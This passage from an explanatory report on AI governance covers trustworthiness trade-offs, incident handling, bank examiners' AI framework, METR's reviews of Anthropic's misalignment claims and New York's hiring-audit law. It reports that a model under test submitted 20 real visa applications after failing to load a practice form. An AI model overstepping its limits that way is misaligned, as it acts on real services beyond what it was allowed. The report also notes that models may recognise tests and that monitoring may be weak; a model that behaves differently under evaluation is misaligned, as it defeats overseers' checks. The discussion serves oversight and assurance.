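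Suppose the Spanish share of the shop's 20,000 monthly conversations rises from 20% to 40%. The chatbot still passes 35% of Spanish conversations and 16% of English ones to staff, so the language gap stays at 19 points and doesn't reach any trigger. But staff now receive 2,800 Spanish conversations a month, twice the 1,400 that the chief executive accepted. The record should therefore include the assumptions behind the decision, such as the share of Spanish conversations, and the shop should set triggers for those as well.

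Updates can upset the balance between trustworthiness goals even when the main performance measure stays steady. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy remains stable, but doctors notice that the system now gives much the same explanation for different patients, which makes the explanations useless to families. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many of the doctors disagree.

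### Declaring measures, weights and thresholds

This disagreement has legal consequences. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Ferrario warns that vague requirements may encourage providers to exploit the ambiguity, because a new assessment is expensive.

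Under the proposed remedy, providers declare and justify their measures, test methods, thresholds and weights, and the rule for combining the results into one level of trustworthiness. After launch, the provider keeps calculating the level by the same rule. Small fluctuations don't matter, but if the system drops from, say, the high band to the medium band, the provider should consider a new assessment. This lets an auditor compare the system in use with the one the provider originally assessed, and it prevents the provider from quietly changing the weights to hide a decline.

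The shop's chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, but its figures show how much depends on the weights. Suppose reliability is 100 minus the percentage of wrong advice, fairness is 100 minus the language gap, and the high band starts at 90:

| | Before | After | Band after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 94 | 98.5 | |
| Fairness | 95 | 81 | |
| Level with weights of 70% and 30% | 94.3 | 93.3 | High |
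| Level with equal weights | 94.5 | 89.8 | Medium |

With the first set of weights, the chatbot stays in the high band even though it exceeds the limit on the language gap. Ferrario accepts some of this, arguing that a temporary decline in one dimension may be tolerable if the others remain high, and that monitoring each dimension separately would cause unnecessary alerts. But one of Ferrario's comparisons, a car's roadworthiness certificate, supports the opposite view, because a car with excellent tyres and no brakes fails the test. Each characteristic therefore needs its own limit. The proposal is untested, as are Ferrario's trustworthiness profiles.

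### Gaps in the handling of AI incidents

Monitoring sometimes reveals an incident rather than gradual drift. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had failed to load a practice copy of a US government form, found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that none were processed. The White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process.

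NIST had held a workshop on such incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report and lists what still needs work:

- NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents need updating.
- Model developers may need new resources to prepare for incidents.
- Monitoring and the collection of evidence need more work.
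- So does the sharing of information about incidents.
- Developers, deployers and users need a clearer division of responsibilities.

Two of these gaps could easily stop the furniture shop from investigating a bad reply. The shop has the conversation, but the supplier may be the only one who knows which version of the model wrote the reply. If the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days and the customer complains after 60, nobody can find out what happened. The contract should specify who keeps which logs, for how long, and how quickly each side must tell the other about a problem.

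Federal guidance may not cover the shop's most likely problems. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, outlines one line of work on attacks and another on misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. Longer waits for Spanish-speaking customers are unlikely to be a priority in either, so the shop has to define for itself what counts as an incident.

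### How records and exceptions go wrong

Some teams write the record after the release, once they know what it needs to justify. Typical signs are a file created after launch, predictions that match every result, and rejected options with no test data. Teams can prevent this by saving a dated version before testing and keeping it unchanged. If a record is late, the team should put the true date on it and separate what they knew at the time from what they learned afterwards.

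Another failure is that the person who accepts the risk bears none of it. This is hard to avoid completely, because the chief executive will never have to wait in the Spanish queue. It is more worrying if the signatory's bonus depends on the launch, or if the record lists the company under "who gains" and customers under "who bears the residual risk" but includes no comment from any customer. Someone who represents the people affected should see the record before anyone signs it, and be able to attach an objection. The shop could also charge the cost of wrong advice to the budget of the director who accepted the risk.

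Temporary exceptions often become permanent because renewing them is easier than fixing the problem. Signs that this is happening are a review date that keeps moving, a reason copied from the previous renewal, and no money for the permanent fix. US federal agencies have to keep a "plan of action and milestones" for each system, which lists unfinished tasks, the resources they need and their completion dates. The shop could go further and make its exception lapse automatically, so that on 1 March the chatbot stops handling Spanish conversations and extra Spanish-speaking staff take over unless the chief executive signs again. Each renewal should include the running total of extra handovers. The new version causes about 760 a month among Spanish-speaking customers, or roughly 2,300 over the three months the chief executive approved and more than 18,000 if the exception lasts two years.

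## How an outsider judges whether the check was done

Suppose a hotel chain wants to buy the furniture shop's chatbot and hires a reviewer to find out whether the shop checked it for side effects. The reviewer wasn't there when the shop made its decision and has only a few days to judge it. These five questions are worth asking in order:

| Question | Evidence that answers it | How to test the evidence |
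|---|---|---|
| Did the shop set its limits first? | A saved list of limits that is older than the first test result | Compare the file's history with the test logs |
| Did it measure every characteristic? | A result for each one, or a reason for leaving it out | Rerun some of the tests |
| Did it try real alternatives? | Test results for the rejected options, including no change | Ask how long the team worked on each option |
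| Did someone with authority decide? | A signature from before the release, and the rule that gave the signatory authority | Interview the signatory without the engineers |
| Has it reopened the decision since? | Monitoring results, alarms and what staff did about them | Compare them with customers' complaints |

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one weakens the answers to later ones. If the shop set its limits after seeing the results, it means little that the chatbot met them. Here the record is fairly reassuring because the chatbot broke one of the limits, and a team that set its limits afterwards would be unlikely to have chosen that one.

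A reviewer rarely has time to rerun every test, but rerunning a random sample can expose errors. If ten of the 100 results in a supplier's file are wrong, rerunning ten chosen at random will expose at least one error about two times in three, and rerunning 25 will do so about 95% of the time. The reviewer has to choose the sample, because a supplier would naturally offer the results it trusts most.

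A monitoring log without alarms can mean that nobody is watching. If a company has ten independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, the chance of a year without an alarm is about one in 500. The reviewer should ask to see the last false alarm and what staff did about it.

A company can pass all five questions and still make a choice the reviewer dislikes. The reviewer should report that disagreement separately, since the company may value the goals differently.

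### What US bank examiners look for

Banks have had outside examiners for much longer than they have had AI. In autumn 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, or "Super Intelligence" in the new federal wording. It has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars, and some components belong to more than one pillar:

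| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for the purpose | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
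| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

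The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure or misuse, so a system that could do more harm may need tighter restrictions, closer human oversight and more independent validation. Technical sophistication matters less than the potential harm. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

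The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to set a separate tolerance for it. A bank can treat a chatbot that misleads borrowers as a compliance risk, and an agent that pays a bill twice as an operational risk. This leaves each problem with people who already know how to deal with it. But a fix that reduces operational risk may increase compliance risk, which another department manages. The framework doesn't require the bank to add up its AI risks.

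None of the sixteen components is about conflicts between goals. The OCC notes that AI can affect several kinds of risk at once, and that the framework may help trace how a problem spreads between them. But privacy and cybersecurity are separate components, and fairness and explainability have none of their own. If a bank started recording every customer conversation to catch fraudsters, an examiner could find that security had improved and privacy had suffered without asking whether the trade-off was worthwhile. That question fits most naturally under independent challenge.

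The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents that act on their own. A conventional fraud detector that only scores payments falls under the OCC's older style of model risk management, which has separate principles.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, an outside reviewer of an AI developer often sees only what the developer agrees to show. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, worked under such an agreement when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

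Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents a kind of assurance case. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A commentary on the 186-page report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating for this risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

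*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

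Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

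These findings are compatible. A stone house may be unlikely to burn down even if its smoke alarm is broken, so an inspector can agree that the risk is low and still reject the alarm's silence as evidence. The inspector's conclusion would no longer hold if the owner added a wooden extension. Likewise, an argument that depends on a model's limited capabilities has to be made again for each more capable model.

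It is realistic to worry that a warning system could fail unnoticed. According to the commentary, Anthropic disclosed that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a model that screens for dangerous content. It then changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks to a worse one.

METR has separated the conclusion from the evidence in other reviews too. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support the company's February 2026 claim that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

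That makes the first of the five questions important. Anthropic's August report has a section on an updated threshold for automating AI research, so a reviewer should ask for the reasons for the change and for results under both the old and new thresholds. What happens when a model crosses a threshold also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's revised safety policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But outsiders can't hold a company to a limit that doesn't oblige it to do anything.

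The November review was part of a deeper investigation in which Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

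Readers can see all of METR's published reasoning in the October review, but it rests on one document written by the company under review. The November assessment draws on far more evidence, most of which readers have to take on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A second reviewer, bound by the same confidentiality, could reduce this problem by examining the same material and reaching a conclusion separately.

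### What happens when one characteristic is audited alone

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish it. They must also tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations such as Hispanic women. The audit doesn't have to cover bias against older or disabled applicants, or the tool's accuracy, privacy or explainability.

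An employer could therefore improve its audit result by making its tool worse. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool selects 300 of the men and 210 of the women for interview. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.7, below the usual four-fifths threshold. The employer then uses the tool to fill only half of the 510 places, selecting 150 men and 105 women, and fills the rest by lottery from the remaining applicants. The lottery adds about 124 men and 131 women, which raises the ratio to 0.86, above the threshold.

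Research on the law has measured compliance, not side effects, so it can't show whether employers do this kind of check. It does show how little an outsider can learn. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found 18 published audits, fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers may have been complying with the law, which gives them a lot of discretion to decide whether their tool is covered. An applicant can't tell whether an employer without an audit uses no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring its duty. The city could remove much of this doubt by requiring employers to publish either an audit or a signed statement of why they don't need one.

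Enforcement has not removed the doubt either. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the New York State Comptroller's audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The department has promised to enforce the law more actively.

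The gap between one and 17 is a good reason to check reviewers' work. A company that passed the city's review could truthfully say so, but a business partner would have learned almost nothing from it. Anyone who relies on a reviewer's approval should ask which tests the reviewer ran and how often they have found a problem.

### What companies report about their own practice

Surveys give a wider view than individual reviews, but they rely on what companies report about themselves. Stanford HAI and McKinsey surveyed business leaders outside China in 2024 and 2025. The share whose organisations had no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. However, organisations rated their practices at 2.3 on average, on a four-point scale where 3 means that all the necessary practices are in place. Many companies evidently adopted policies before they could carry them out.

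The main obstacles in 2025 were gaps in knowledge and training (59%), limited resources or budgets (48%), unclear regulation (41%) and technical limitations (38%). Respondents were also more likely to be reducing some risks than others:

| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% |
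| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |

The share of companies working to reduce fairness risks fell from 29% to 22% in a year, while the share working on inaccuracy rose by 16 points. Some companies may use AI only for tasks where fairness hardly matters, such as finding faults in machinery. But if a company uses AI to make decisions about people, a reviewer with little time should start with fairness and explainability, where side effects are most likely to have gone unmeasured.

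Organisations have also become less satisfied with how they handle AI incidents. The share that rated their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and "good" fell from 39% to 24%, while "needs improvement" rose from 13% to 21%. Only 8% of organisations reported incidents in each year, so the ratings may come from few respondents. If 80 organisations had answered each year, the fall in "excellent" could easily be due to chance, but the fall in "excellent" and "good" combined, from 67% to 42%, probably would not be. Lower ratings may be a good sign if organisations have begun to judge themselves more strictly.

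The survey results don't show how many companies test a fix for its effects on other goals. Stanford HAI notes that the lack of a shared framework for trade-offs also makes it hard to tell whether the field is getting better at managing them. A reviewer can judge whether one hospital followed its own limits, but can't easily tell whether it gave up more accuracy for privacy than other hospitals would have.

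Public information about the underlying models is getting scarcer too. The average score on an index of how much developers disclose fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and individual developers' scores ranged from 14 to 95. A hospital or a shop that builds on a model from one of the more secretive developers may be unable to answer a reviewer's questions.

### What researchers have neglected

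Academic research helps reviewers more with testing a model than with judging how people use it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) screened 235 articles that mentioned trustworthiness, from two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, and reviewed the 43 that dealt with it in substance. It found progress in defining technical attributes such as robustness and transparency, but concluded that research often favours technical precision over social and ethical questions. It also described trustworthiness as contested and shaped by whoever has the power to define it.

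The search covered only two conferences and relied on a single word, "trustworthiness", so it would have missed a study of hospital staff that never used that word. The finding is more striking because these conferences exist to bring other disciplines into computer science. A review of purely technical conferences would probably have found even less about social questions.

Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish the values designers intend, those they build into a system and those it achieves in practice. For the sepsis model, the hospital intends to protect patients and builds that aim into the alert threshold. But patients are safer only if a nurse notices the alert, believes it and has time to respond. If nurses have learned to ignore the alerts because so many are false, every result in the hospital's file can be correct while patients still go untreated. A reviewer could discover this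 by spending a shift on the ward and counting how many alerts lead anyone to examine the patient.
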